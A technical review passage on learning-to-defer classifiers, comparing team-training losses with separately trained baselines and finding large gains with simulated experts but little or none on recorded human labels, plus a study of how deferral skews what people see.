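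On these data, the losses that Mao and colleagues designed came close to 100% system accuracy as the training set grew, while two earlier team-training losses for several experts did not. This confirms the theory of realizable consistency, which covers cases where a perfect system is possible. For other cases, Mao and colleagues claim only that their losses match the earlier ones.

Their image experiments support this. With two experts who each know 30% of the classes, the new loss scored 0.2 to 0.5 points above the better of the two older losses on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). It also used far more human time. On SVHN, the model trained with the new loss classified 27% of the images without deferring to an expert, compared with 65% and 79% for the older losses.

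A further experiment adds a third expert, who knows the remaining 40% of the classes, and the system only chooses among the three. Exactly one expert is right on each image, so the system has to sort images into three groups of classes. Always picking the third expert, regardless of the image, would score 40%. On Tiny ImageNet, the system scored 46.6% with the new loss and 45.8% with the older one, both only slightly above that baseline.

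### Simulated radiologists

In Mozannar and Sontag's CheXpert experiment, the simulated radiologist is more accurate on X-rays that show a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. The assumption is that patients with these devices often have a medical history that a radiologist would know. The researchers tested five findings, including an enlarged heart, and varied the radiologist's accuracy on X-rays with and without devices.

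They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the finding gets a higher score than one without it. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1, and it can't be converted into points of system accuracy. For each method, they took the highest value at any coverage. The figures below are the lead of $L_{CE}$ over confidence comparison, averaged over the five findings:

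| Radiologist's accuracy with support devices | Accuracy without | Average lead of $L_{CE}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0.007 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.015 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.027 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.018 |

The lead of $L_{CE}$ was smallest when the radiologist was equally accurate on both kinds of patient, and it mostly grew as the gap in accuracy widened, though the last row was an exception. The baselines were stronger here than on CIFAR-10 because the researchers corrected the baselines' probabilities on validation data. The researchers also included a form of selective prediction, which trailed $L_{CE}$ by roughly twice as much as confidence comparison did. These two baselines performed equally well only when the radiologist was equally accurate on both kinds of patient, as the theory predicts.

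Simulation also let the researchers give the human information that the model lacks. In one test, they blanked out the left part of every X-ray, which made the task harder for the networks but not for the simulated radiologist, because that program works from the target and never uses the image. Every system's best score fell, and $L_{CE}$ kept its lead. There would be the same reason to defer to a real radiologist who sees more than the model, but the size of the benefit here depends on accuracies that the researchers chose.

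### Teams of specialists

Adding an expert should never hurt a deferral system, since the system can always ignore the newcomer. Liu and colleagues found that it often does hurt. They added specialists to the pool and compared the multi-expert versions of $L_{CE}$ and the one-vs-all loss with their own method, PiCCE, which also appeared in the CIFAR-10H experiment of Montreuil and colleagues. System accuracy, averaged over three runs, was:

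| Loss | CIFAR-100, 4 specialists | CIFAR-100, 20 specialists | ImageNet, 4 specialists | ImageNet, 20 specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_{CE}$ | 81.5% | 78.9% | 57.3% | 52.0% |
| $L_{CE}$ with PiCCE | 81.7% | 81.9% | 57.9% | 58.7% |
| One-vs-all | 80.5% | 77.1% | 54.2% | 33.4% |
| One-vs-all with PiCCE | 80.9% | 81.4% | 57.6% | 57.8% |

As on CIFAR-10H, the many deferral terms of the multi-expert $L_{CE}$ crowd out the classifier's own answer. PiCCE keeps only one of them, for the correct expert $j$ to whom the network currently gives the highest probability $p_{\perp j}$:

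$$L_{PiCCE}=-\log p_y-\log\max_{j:\,m_j=y}p_{\perp j}.$$

If no expert is right, the second term disappears. At the minimum of this loss, each answer's probability is divided by 1 plus the chance that at least one expert is right, so the divisor is never more than 2. With the ordinary $L_{CE}$ and 20 dog specialists, the divisor for a photograph of a dog is about 16.

The crowding should directly affect only dogs, which make up 12% of the ImageNet test images, because the experts almost never guess the other classes correctly. But performance with the one-vs-all loss fell by almost 21 points as the number of specialists rose from 4 to 20, so it must also have got worse on images that no specialist could help with. One network produces all the answers, so damage in one part of the task can evidently spread to other parts.

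These results don't measure the gain from team training, because Liu and colleagues compared team-training losses only with each other, not with separately trained systems. PiCCE's lead of almost 7 points over $L_{CE}$ on ImageNet shows that it fixes a fault in $L_{CE}$. A separately trained classifier wouldn't have that fault, because its training doesn't involve the experts.

The new specialists themselves added little. Increasing their number from 4 to 20 on CIFAR-100 gives 32 more classes an expert who is 94% accurate instead of 75%. An ideal system could gain up to 6 points from this, but the PiCCE version of $L_{CE}$ gained 0.2. To pick the right specialist, the rejector has to narrow an image down to two classes out of 100, and a network that can do that can nearly classify the image itself. On ImageNet, where 16 more specialists could add about 1 point at most, the same loss gained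 0.8.

The news experiment in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* simulates experts whose knowledge changes on a known schedule, which recorded labels could hardly supply. The first expert starts out knowing categories 1 and 2 and ends up knowing 3 and 4, the other two change in similar ways, and all three are unavailable at times. The system handles 100,000 articles one at a time. After each, it learns only whether the answer it used was right, so it must occasionally try other options to notice a change. The system largely kept up with the changes, since the experts it consulted remained highly accurate. The researchers chose the schedule, so the experiment does not show how quickly real experts change.

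### Recorded labels with added errors

The CIFAR-10H test in the same online-deferral paper uses three hybrid experts, each a group of workers whose recorded labels have noise added on six of the ten classes. The noise lowers each group's accuracy from about 95% to about 44%.

A group gets about 56 of every 100 answers wrong, and only about 2 of those errors fall on the four classes where the workers' labels were left unchanged. Almost none of the errors therefore come from the workers themselves. The experiment would hardly change if they were replaced with a program that answers correctly on those four classes and guesses on the other six.

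The result can still show whether the algorithm finds a large speciality from limited feedback, which was the purpose of the test, but not whether groups of crowd workers have specialities worth finding. The original labels contain some evidence on that, since workers were about 7 points less accurate on cats than on horses. The added noise obscures this difference because it lowers a group's accuracy on a class by about 85 points.

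Liu and colleagues built a different kind of hybrid using Chaoyang, a set of tissue images labeled by three annotators. They dropped the annotator who is 99% accurate, kept the two who are 87% and 91% accurate, and added up to six simulated pathologists with the same settings. The simulated pathologists answer independently of each other. Real pathologists with similar training would probably share some mistakes, so adding six of them would help less than adding six simulated ones.

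The error rates in this test are also surprisingly low. With the two real pathologists and $L_{CE}$, the system deferred 46% of images and was wrong on 1.3% of all images. Even if the classifier made no mistakes, the pathologists must have been at least 97% accurate on the images they received. That is well above their reported accuracy, so the test images may have been unusually easy for them.

A hybrid would be more informative about people only if its added errors resembled ones that someone has measured. Mou and colleagues came closer to this when they gave their simulated experts the accuracy curves of three real annotators. But overall accuracy doesn't determine which images a person gets wrong, which matters a great deal for deferral.

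Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images and gets only 50 of the hardest 100 right. A simulated expert that is 90% accurate and makes errors at random would get about 90 of those 100 right. A person with the same overall accuracy might also find those images hard, and get 60 of them right and 840 of the other 900. Deferring the 100 hard images would then raise the system's overall accuracy by about 4 percentage points with the simulated expert, but by only 1 with the person.

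## Gains on recorded labels beside gains with simulated experts

Experiments with simulated experts usually also differ from experiments with recorded labels in other ways, such as the network and the baselines. The 2023 benchmark by Mozannar and colleagues removes some of these differences by applying the same seven methods to both kinds of expert and splitting every dataset 70-10-20. Within each task, all methods train with the same learning rate for the same number of epochs.

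### The 2023 results in one table

Three of the benchmark's tasks use simulated experts. Two use synthetic cases that the researchers generated from a random linear system. In the realizable version, some linear classifier and linear rejector together make no errors. In the non-realizable version, no such pair exists because the targets and the expert's answers contain random errors. The third task uses CIFAR-10 photographs and an expert who is always right on five classes and guesses on the other five.

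The other nine tasks use recorded labels from five datasets. One dataset is COMPAS (spelled COMPASS in the benchmark), in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend.

The table gives the system accuracy of $L_{RS}$, the realizable surrogate, and of the two separately trained baselines. The last column, calculated from these scores, is the accuracy of $L_{RS}$ minus that of the better baseline, in percentage points.

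| Task | Expert | $L_{RS}$ | Selective prediction | Confidence comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, realizable | simulated | 97.9% | 88.2% | 91.8% | +6.1 |
| Synthetic, non-realizable | simulated | 87.9% | 79.7% | 83.6% | +4.3 |
| CIFAR-10, expert knows five classes | simulated | 79.5% | 74.7% | 62.1% | +4.8 |
| COMPAS | recorded | 67.0% | 67.8% | 67.7% | −0.8 |
| CIFAR-10H | recorded | 96.9% | 96.6% | 96.8% | +0.1 |
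| Hate-speech tweets | recorded | 92.4% | 92.6% | 92.1% | −0.2 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 80 | recorded | 91.2% | 91.0% | 90.8% | +0.2 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 95 | recorded | 86.5% | 87.5% | 86.8% | −1.0 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 110 | recorded | 80.2% | 80.9% | 79.2% | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 125 | recorded | 75.5% | 75.6% | 74.3% | −0.1 |
| Pneumothorax | recorded | 97.6% | 97.2% | 97.8% | −0.2 |
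| Airspace opacity | recorded | 91.3% | 89.9% | 90.5% | +0.8 |

The mean gain is 5.1 points with simulated experts and −0.2 points with recorded labels. The smallest gain with a simulated expert is more than five times the largest gain with recorded labels.

Picking the better baseline from the test scores lowers the gains slightly, because the higher of two noisy scores is partly luck. With selective prediction as the baseline throughout, the mean gains are 7.6 points for simulated experts and −0.1 for recorded labels. With confidence comparison throughout, they are 9.3 and 0.3. The contrast between the two kinds of expert therefore doesn't depend on the choice of baseline.

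Each score is an average over random splits (five for the real datasets), and the results table has no error bars. If the nine recorded-label tasks were independent, their mean gain would have a standard error of about 0.2 points. The true uncertainty is larger because four of the tasks use the same ImageNet-16H photographs. The mean gain is also −0.2 points when the five datasets are weighted equally.

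Two chest X-ray tasks are missing from the published table. On both, no method beat the human alone and $L_{RS}$ always deferred, so its gain over the baselines was probably zero or slightly positive. Counting both as zero would leave the mean gain at −0.2. The systems compared also used different amounts of human time, since coverage differed between methods.

### Rankings that do not carry over

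The benchmark includes four other team-training losses. Subtracting the better baseline from each of their scores gives these mean gains, again in points:

| Loss | Three tasks with simulated experts | Nine tasks with recorded labels |
|---|---|---|
| $L_{RS}$ | +5.1 | −0.2 |
| One-vs-all | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| $L_{CE}$ | +0.1 | −1.3 |
| Differentiable triage | −3.7 | −2.8 |
| Mixture of experts | −6.2 | −3.1 |

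Only $L_{RS}$ has a large average gain with simulated experts. Mozannar and colleagues designed both this loss and the synthetic data, and the realizable version of the data meets the exact conditions for the guarantee on $L_{RS}$. The CIFAR-10 task is a fairer test because its expert comes from earlier work. On that task, $L_{RS}$ beats the better baseline by 4.8 points, one-vs-all by 3.9 and $L_{CE}$ by 3.8. With about 12,000 test images, a lead of 4.8 points is about 576 images, far too many to be explained by chance.

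The mixture-of-experts loss ranks first on the realizable data, with 99.2%, and last on the noisiest version of ImageNet-16H, with 60.4%. Its theoretical guarantee, realizable consistency, explains the first result. The only other loss in the comparison with this guarantee, $L_{RS}$, scores 97.9%, while the remaining five methods score between 87.0% and 91.8%. On the non-realizable data, where the guarantee no longer applies, the mixture-of-experts loss drops to 77.4% and ranks sixth of seven.

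This loss also ranks last on the CIFAR-10 task, with 55.0% accuracy. The expert's own accuracy is the same, so the system was probably deferring every image, as it seems to have done on the noisiest ImageNet-16H photographs. Good results on the realizable data therefore did not predict good results with another simulated expert or with people.

Selective prediction, by contrast, ranks fifth or sixth on all three tasks with simulated experts but has the highest score on four of the nine tasks with recorded labels. Its average over those nine tasks is 86.6%, compared with 86.5% for $L_{RS}$ and 86.2% for confidence comparison. A researcher who chose a method from the simulations alone would have rejected selective prediction, although it does as well as any method on recorded labels and needs no model of the human.

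Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying confidence comparison first and say that it often outperforms selective prediction. It does so on two of the three tasks with simulated experts, but on only three of the nine with recorded labels.

Choosing the best of the five team-training losses for each task by test score favours team training, but even then the mean gain on recorded labels is 0.0 points. The poor results are therefore not specific to $L_{RS}$.

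### Does a weaker classifier explain the gains?

In theory, team training can help only if the classifier can't be optimal on every input. The network for the simulated CIFAR-10 task has three convolutional layers and no pretraining, while all the image tasks with recorded labels use large pretrained networks. The gains on CIFAR-10 may therefore be due to the weak classifier rather than the simulated expert.

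Mozannar and Sontag tested the same kind of expert in 2020 with a WideResNet, which was right on 90.5% of images by itself. Together with the CIFAR-10H experiments, this makes it possible to compare the lead of $L_{CE}$ over confidence comparison across networks:

| Network | Expert who knows some classes | Recorded labels from CIFAR-10H |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, trained from scratch | +16.4 (five known classes) | not tested |
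| WideResNet, trained from scratch | +0.5 to +1.0 (average over experts) | +1.2 |
| WideResNet, pretrained | not tested | −0.8 |

The lead shrinks from 16.4 points to about 1 as the network gets stronger. The WideResNet's lead is 0.9 points at five known classes, so the difference isn't due to comparing one expert with an average over ten.

However, most of the 16.4-point lead comes from the poor performance of one baseline, confidence comparison. On the three-layer network it scored only 62.1%, while selective prediction scored 74.7%, so $L_{CE}$ led the better baseline by 3.8 points. The small network trained for 100 epochs and could easily have become overconfident, which hurts confidence comparison more than selective prediction. The 2020 experiment did not include selective prediction, so its lead of about 1 point may also be too high.

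The middle row is evidence against a simple rule that gains are smaller on recorded labels than with simulated experts. With similar networks and the same kind of photographs, the lead on recorded labels was at least as large as the lead with simulated experts. But the lead on recorded labels was over a weak baseline, and it disappeared in the 2023 benchmark.

Wilder and colleagues provide further evidence that joint training can improve results on recorded labels when the classifier is weak. On both Galaxy Zoo and the lymph node slides, jointly training their decision-theoretic methods helped the smallest networks most. These gains may be overstated because the study has no selective prediction baseline. But the jointly trained classifier also lost accuracy where volunteers or pathologists could compensate for it, which is harder to attribute to a poor baseline.

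### COMPAS and the limits of linear models

COMPAS is the clearest test of whether a simple classifier is enough to produce a gain. Both the classifier and the rejector are linear, as on the synthetic data, and the dataset has only about 1,000 cases. The human predictions are separate from the target, so a person's own vote can't inflate their measured accuracy.

On COMPAS, $L_{RS}$ scored 0.8 points below selective prediction, a difference of fewer than two of the roughly 200 test cases. One-vs-all had the highest score, 68.2%, less than one case above selective prediction. All seven methods scored between 66.2% and 68.2%, a range of about four cases, so the COMPAS results provide no evidence that team training helps or hurts.

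The synthetic tasks and COMPAS use the same kind of model, so linearity can't by itself account for gains of 4 to 6 points. A linear classifier loses accuracy only if a more flexible one could do better with the same information. On COMPAS, a more flexible classifier may hardly do better, because whether someone reoffends depends on many things that a short description of a defendant doesn't contain. On the synthetic data, the researchers picked the targets in the expert's region at random, and a linear boundary that tries to fit them loses accuracy on the other cases. A classifier that ignores that region avoids this loss.

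ImageNet-16H fits this explanation too. Only the last layer of its network is trainable, so the classifier is technically linear, but it has enough features to fit both the images it could defer to people and those it labels itself. Having to label every image probably lowers its accuracy only slightly.

Another possibility is that COMPAS offers a gain but the losses fail to find it. Mozannar and colleagues developed a method that can check this for linear models. It doesn't use a surrogate loss. A solver searches directly for the linear classifier and rejector with the fewest system errors on the training cases. For each case $i$, let $t_i$ be 1 if the classifier is wrong and $r_i$ be 1 if the system defers. The classifier's contribution to the errors is $t_i(1-r_i)$, and this product of two unknowns makes the search difficult. Because both are 0 or 1, the researchers can replace it with

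$$t_i(1-r_i)=\max(0,\;t_i-r_i),$$

which they can express with linear constraints. The problem then becomes a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem for commercial solvers.

In one experiment with 1,000 cases of non-realizable synthetic data, the best possible error was 7.5%. The exact solver reached 11.2%, $L_{RS}$ 17.8%, and the best of the other methods, $L_{CE}$, 21.4%. The smooth losses therefore missed much of the available improvement. Something similar could happen with recorded labels. COMPAS is small enough for the exact solver, but the benchmark's results table omits it.

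### How sharply the expert's accuracy varies

Two tasks in the 2023 benchmark happen to be similar in overall difficulty but have very different gains:

| | CIFAR-10, simulated expert | ImageNet-16H, noise 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's overall accuracy | 55% | 60% |
| Selective prediction | 74.7% | 75.6% |
| $L_{RS}$ | 79.5% | 75.5% |
| Gain from team training | +4.8 | −0.1 |
| Training images | about 42,000 | 840 |
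| What the training changes | a whole three-layer network | the last layer of a pretrained network |

The simulated and human experts have similar average accuracy, so a generally stronger expert can't explain the gain on CIFAR-10. The simulated expert is 100% accurate on half of the classes and 10% accurate on the other half. People labeling noisy photographs are unlikely to show such a sharp split between classes.

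Suppose a classifier trained for its own accuracy is right on 80% of the images in each half of the classes. If it were trained only on the second half, it would be right on 86% of the images there.

- The simulated expert is right on 100% of the first half and 10% of the second. The system defers the first half either way, so separate training scores 90% and team training scores 93%.
- A person with the same 55% average is right on 74% of the first half and 36% of the second. A separately trained system keeps every image and scores 80%. A team-trained system that left the first half to the person would also score 80%, because the 6 points it gained on one half would be lost on the other.

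Specialising helps only where the human is good enough to take over, and the rejector must be able to identify those cases from the image. This is relatively easy when the expert's strengths follow the classes, since the network is already learning to tell the classes apart. On ImageNet-16H, Steyvers and colleagues found photographs that people recognised and classifiers didn't, but a rejector can use this only if those photographs share visible features.

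When simulated experts have milder specialities, the gains are much closer to those on recorded labels. In the 2020 hate-speech experiment, Mozannar and Sontag simulated experts whose accuracy differed by at most 15 points between dialects, and $L_{CE}$ led confidence comparison by an average of only 0.15 points over three experts. In their chest X-ray experiment, the lead of $L_{CE}$ grew as they raised the simulated radiologist's accuracy on patients with support devices from 70% to 100% and kept it at 70% for everyone else. The CIFAR-10H annotators' accuracy differs by about 7 points between cats and horses, while the simulated CIFAR-10 expert's accuracy differs by 90 points between known and unknown classes.

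With redundant experts, team training can even do considerable harm. Montreuil and colleagues trained a ResNet-12 on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose right and wrong answers come from a shared random variable, so that they largely duplicate each other. System accuracy, averaged over four runs, was:

| Method | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled loss | 91.8% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
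| Classifier alone | 91.0% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 86.0% | 85.9% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 82.7% | 78.3% |

The decoupled loss is again close to confidence comparison. Here the whole network was trainable, so the two parts could influence each other through shared features, but the classifier's own accuracy stayed at about 91%. PiCCE, which trains the classifier and the deferral decisions through one shared softmax, scored about 6 points lower than the decoupled loss. The decoupled loss also had the highest system accuracy with recorded CIFAR-10H labels, so training the two parts almost separately did better with both kinds of expert.

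A simulation can therefore favour either side, depending on what it contains. Montreuil and colleagues also built synthetic tasks that each target a weakness in one competing loss. In a task with a rare specialist, the model trained with the decoupled loss chose the specialist 99.4% of the time when other experts were also right, and the model trained with PiCCE never did. But with ten CIFAR-10H workers, the classifiers trained with these two losses differed by only 0.2 points in accuracy.

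The most direct test of this explanation would keep the photographs, network and training set the same and vary only how much the expert's accuracy differs between classes. One expert could have the class accuracies measured on CIFAR-10H, and others could have progressively larger differences. None of these experiments does this, so the two tasks in the first table above are only suggestive, because they differ in the network and the number of training images as well as the expert.

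### Scarce data and accurate humans

Small training sets might also favour team training, but the evidence is mixed. With five known classes, $L_{CE}$ led confidence comparison by almost 8 points with 2,000 CIFAR-10 training images and by 0.9 points with the full training set. In the 2023 benchmark, gains tended to be larger on tasks with more training data. The simulated CIFAR-10 task had about 42,000 training images and a gain of 4.8 points. The five smallest recorded-label tasks, COMPAS and the four noise levels of ImageNet-16H, had at most 840 training cases each and an average gain of −0.5 points. The other four recorded-label tasks had between about 2,800 and 17,000 training cases each and an average gain of +0.1 points.

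The negative average on the smallest tasks may come from tuning. Selective prediction has only a threshold to tune on the validation set, while $L_{RS}$ also has $\alpha$. With 100 to 120 validation cases, the value of $\alpha$ that scores best could easily be a poor choice for new cases.

Mozannar and Sontag's chest X-ray experiment is further evidence that data scarcity isn't a general explanation. They trained on varying shares of the CheXpert data, with a simulated radiologist who was always right on patients with support devices and right 70% of the time on the rest. $L_{CE}$ beat the baselines at every training-set size and kept improving with more data after the baselines had begun to level off. One reason may be that the radiologist's accuracy depends on a feature visible in the X-ray, which a network can learn to use better with more examples.

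Too little training data could still hide a gain on recorded labels. A network needs few examples to learn that an expert knows dogs but not trucks. It could need thousands of human answers to learn which noisy photographs of dogs people recognise, and accurate people rarely make the mistakes that provide most of this information.

High human accuracy also limits the possible gain directly. On CIFAR-10H, the better baseline is wrong on only 3.2% of images, so a gain of 5 points is impossible. To allow for this, the gain can be expressed as a share of the errors that the better baseline makes:

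| Task | Errors of the better baseline | Share of those errors that $L_{RS}$ removes |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, realizable | 8.2% | 74% |
| Synthetic, non-realizable | 16.4% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, simulated expert | 25.3% | 19% |
| Airspace opacity | 9.5% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10H | 3.2% | 3% |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 125 | 24.4% | −0.4% |
| COMPAS | 32.2% | −2% |

The two kinds of expert still differ widely on this measure. The share is between −9% and 8% for all nine recorded-label tasks and at least 19% for the simulated ones. The gain on CIFAR-10H can't be large in absolute terms because there is little room for improvement, but that doesn't explain the lack of gain on the noisiest photographs or on COMPAS, where the baselines still make many errors. Some of those errors may be unavoidable, especially on COMPAS, so this comparison doesn't fully correct for the difference in difficulty.

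### Averaged annotators and individual ones

All the recorded-label tasks in the 2023 benchmark treat answers from several people as if they came from one expert. Averaging across people can hide individual specialities, as in the earlier example of two annotators who are each perfect on half the classes. A simulated expert is a single consistent individual, so combining annotators could explain part of the difference in gains.

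Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, tested single-expert and multi-expert methods on both simulated and real annotators. The score is again the area under the curve of system accuracy against coverage, multiplied by 100. The table compares the best of three single-expert methods with a multi-expert learning-to-defer method. The differences were calculated from the published scores.

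| Dataset | Experts | Best single-expert method | Multi-expert method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | three simulated | 77.60 | 78.84 | +1.2 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | two simulated | 88.48 | 89.55 | +1.1 |
| Galaxy Zoo | two simulated | 91.65 | 92.38 | +0.7 |
| Chaoyang | two pathologists | 81.91 | 83.02 | +1.1 |
| Chaoyang | three pathologists | 84.07 | 87.93 | +3.9 |
| NIH, airspace opacity | three readers | 88.63 | 90.14 | +1.5 |
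| MiceBone | eight annotators | 81.19 | 82.31 | +1.1 |

Telling experts apart helped at least as much with real annotators as with simulated experts. The average gain was 1.0 with simulated experts and 1.9 with real annotators. The figure for real annotators falls to 1.2 without the three-pathologist version of Chaoyang, in which one pathologist is right 99% of the time. These results give some support to the idea that averaging hides useful information in recorded labels.

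A gain on recorded labels doesn't establish that real annotators have specialities. The three readers of the NIH X-rays are right on about 89%, 94% and 80% of cases, so a system could gain by learning who is best overall, without learning which X-rays each person reads well. The MiceBone dataset is more informative because its annotators' accuracies are all between 84% and 86%, but methods can also get different results on it because of chance differences between the training and test images.

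The comparison measures the benefit of distinguishing between experts, not the gain from team training. It includes no selective prediction or confidence comparison baselines, and the single- and multi-expert methods use different losses. A multi-expert version of confidence comparison could also choose the best annotator, so a separately trained system might get some of the same benefit.

The system that Zhang and colleagues propose adds a third option, in which it combines the classifier's answer with that of a chosen expert. They trained it for a target coverage by adding a penalty to the loss,

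$$\big[\max(0,\;\varepsilon-\bar g)\big]^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the target and $\bar g$ is the average probability of using the classifier alone. The penalty is zero once the classifier handles enough cases. This makes comparisons at equal human time more reliable than moving a threshold after training. On Chaoyang, versions of the system trained for 20% and 60% coverage produced clearly different curves when the researchers moved the threshold afterwards.

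The new system beat the best competing method by 7.7 on CIFAR-100 and by 0.9 to 2.8 on the other six tasks. The CIFAR-100 experts are sharply specialised, each labelling 6 or 7 groups of classes correctly and mislabelling half the images in the rest. Here too, simulation alone did not produce a large improvement, since the leads with simulated experts on HAM10000 and Galaxy Zoo, 1.3 and 0.9, are no larger than most of those with real annotators. These leads also partly reflect the extra option of combining answers, so they aren't gains from team training alone either.

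Some improvements to the losses do carry over from simulated to real experts. Liu and colleagues compared PiCCE with the ordinary multi-expert version of $L_{CE}$ on both. The table gives PiCCE's lead in points of system accuracy, calculated from their error rates, which are averages over three runs:

| Experts | Lead with four experts | Lead with eight experts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, animal specialists | +0.2 | +0.7 |
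| ImageNet, dog specialists | +0.6 | +2.2 |
| MiceBone, real annotators | +0.7 | +3.4 |
| Chaoyang, two pathologists and the rest simulated | +0.2 | +1.3 |

PiCCE's lead with eight experts is largest on MiceBone. PiCCE corrects the crowding out of the classifier that occurs when many experts are right on the same image, which is common among real annotators. If eight people are each right about 85% of the time, an image has almost seven correct experts on average. The animal specialists can crowd out the classifier only on the half of CIFAR-100 that shows living things, because they are almost never right on the other classes. All of these leads are over another team-training loss, not over separate training.

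## What a recorded label cannot show about a human who is deferred to

Recorded labels let researchers measure the effect of deferring more fully than they could in a hospital or on a moderation platform. But replaying the labels assumes that people would have given the same answers if a deferral system had sent them the cases, and a few experiments now cast doubt on that.

### What replay can measure

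Palomba and colleagues treat deferring a case like giving a patient a drug. A doctor never learns how the same patient would have done without the drug. Similarly, a deferral system in use acts on only one answer per case, so the other answer can be missing. A hospital that divides its X-rays between a model and its radiologists may have the radiologist's answer only for the deferred X-rays and the model's only for the others. A moderation platform can run its classifier on every post, but it has human answers only for the deferred ones.

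With recorded labels, both answers exist for every case. Suppose the system defers $n_1$ of $n$ test cases, and let $\tau$ be the human's accuracy on those cases minus the classifier's. Then

$$\text{system accuracy}-\text{classifier accuracy}=\frac{n_1}{n}\,\tau .$$

A small rise in system accuracy can therefore come from a large effect on the few cases that the human received. These are the results at a target coverage of 90% for the most accurate method on each of three datasets:

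| Dataset | Method | Human's advantage on deferred cases ($\tau$) | Classifier alone | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | confidence comparison | 27.7 points | 93.9% | 96.5% |
| Hate-speech tweets | $L_{RS}$ | 29.5 points | 87.8% | 90.8% |
| Galaxy Zoo | confidence comparison | 9.6 points | 84.3% | 85.3% |

On chest X-rays with airspace opacity as the target, $\tau$ for $L_{RS}$ peaked at 20.9 points, at 80% coverage. All of these effects except the one on Galaxy Zoo are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. None of them is a gain from team training, and selective prediction had a larger $\tau$ on CIFAR-10H, at 32.0 points.

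Researchers can also calculate $\tau$ for any group of cases. Deferring raised accuracy on the deferred X-rays by up to 26.2 points for male patients, while the effect for female patients was smaller and not statistically significant. A significant result in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ, but a hospital would want to know about the possible difference before using the system.

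When only one answer per case is available, Palomba and colleagues instead estimate the effect of deferring at the deferral threshold, using what economists call a regression discontinuity design. Cases with a deferral score just above the threshold go to the human, and cases just below it stay with the classifier. If the two sets of cases are otherwise alike, a jump in accuracy at the threshold measures the effect of deferring.

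Comparing cases near the deferral threshold gives much weaker evidence than having both the human's and the classifier's answer for each case. For confidence comparison on CIFAR-10H at 90% coverage, the estimated effect of deferral was 26.0 points at the threshold and 27.7 points over all deferred images. The threshold estimate was not statistically significant after correction, because few test images lie near the threshold, but the estimate over all deferred images was. The method also assumes that human and classifier accuracy change smoothly with the deferral score. Palomba and colleagues note that this assumption could fail if people put extra effort into the cases a system sends them.

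### The same-answer assumption

Replay has the stronger requirement that people be as accurate on a deferred case as they were when they labelled it for the dataset, regardless of what they know about the system or which other cases it sends them. Palomba and colleagues state the last part explicitly, assuming that the outcome of one case doesn't depend on whether the system defers the others.

If deferral changes human accuracy on the deferred cases by $\delta$ points and coverage is $c$, system accuracy in use differs from the replayed score by $(1-c)\,\delta$ points. A 10-point drop in human accuracy lowers system accuracy by 1 point at 90% coverage and by 5 points at 50%.

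The ranking of two methods can also change if one defers more. In Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 experiment on CIFAR-10H, $L_{CE}$ with imputation beat confidence comparison by 1.2 points, but it deferred 48% of the images and confidence comparison only 21%. If people were 4.3 points less accurate on deferred images than their recorded labels suggest, the two systems would be equally accurate.

### How deferral changes the mix of cases

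People who label a dataset usually see a fixed or random mix of classes, but a deferral system selects which cases a human sees. *Too Much of the Same* measured this selection for $L_{RS}$, selective prediction and confidence comparison. In its chest X-ray data, 3.21% of the training images showed a pneumothorax. At a target coverage of 90%, the three methods deferred 38.1%, 48.3% and 46% of the pneumothorax images, but only about a tenth of all images.

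If pneumothorax is as rare in the test set as in the training set, about 12% to 16% of the deferred X-rays would show it. A radiologist who reads only deferred images would then see the disease four to five times as often as before, but most of the images would still not show it.

The researchers then reduced one class's share of the training data on three other datasets. The classifier had fewer examples of that class to learn from, and all three methods deferred it more often. The table shows the class's share of the deferred cases before and after the reduction, again at 90% coverage:

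| Dataset | $L_{RS}$ | Selective prediction | Confidence comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | 51.3% → 89.7% | 53.2% → 91.2% | 45.9% → 67.4% |
| Hate-speech tweets | 47.2% → 92.5% | 47.4% → 91.9% | 50.2% → 89.8% |
| CIFAR-10H | 5.6% → 29.9% | 6.8% → 27.3% | 6.5% → 33.0% |

A deferred set can consist almost entirely of one class when the training data under-represent that class. On Galaxy Zoo, the skew also depends on the deferral method, so people working with different systems would see quite different sets of galaxies.

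### A test with 226 people

To test whether a skewed set changes people's answers, the same researchers recruited 300 people on Prolific, a website for paid studies, and kept the 226 who had left the browser tab no more than once. Participants read that an AI model had classified a set of galaxies but had passed 150 of them to a human. They then judged whether each of 150 galaxies that $L_{RS}$ had deferred was smooth or non-smooth, without learning whether their answers were right.

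The images came from the same two pools in every condition, 135 smooth galaxies and 135 non-smooth ones. Only the mix differed:

| Galaxies shown (smooth / non-smooth) | Participants | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth | Accuracy on all 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 / 75 | 73 | 72% | 78% | 75% |
| 135 / 15 | 72 | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 15 / 135 | 81 | 79% | 65% | 66% |

The 78% and 65% for non-smooth galaxies are calculated from the overall averages. People did worse on whichever class dominated their set. Compared with the balanced set, accuracy fell by 10 points on smooth galaxies when most were smooth, and by about 13 points on non-smooth galaxies when most were non-smooth. Replaying recorded labels would have given the same answer for a galaxy in all three conditions.

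The skew doesn't seem to have made people much worse at telling the classes apart. With both classes weighted equally, accuracy in the three groups was 75%, 74% and 72%, and the study found no significant difference. Instead, people changed how readily they gave each answer. The accuracies imply that people who saw 90% smooth galaxies answered "smooth" only 57% of the time, and those who saw 90% non-smooth galaxies answered "non-smooth" about 60% of the time, as if both groups expected a fairly even split.

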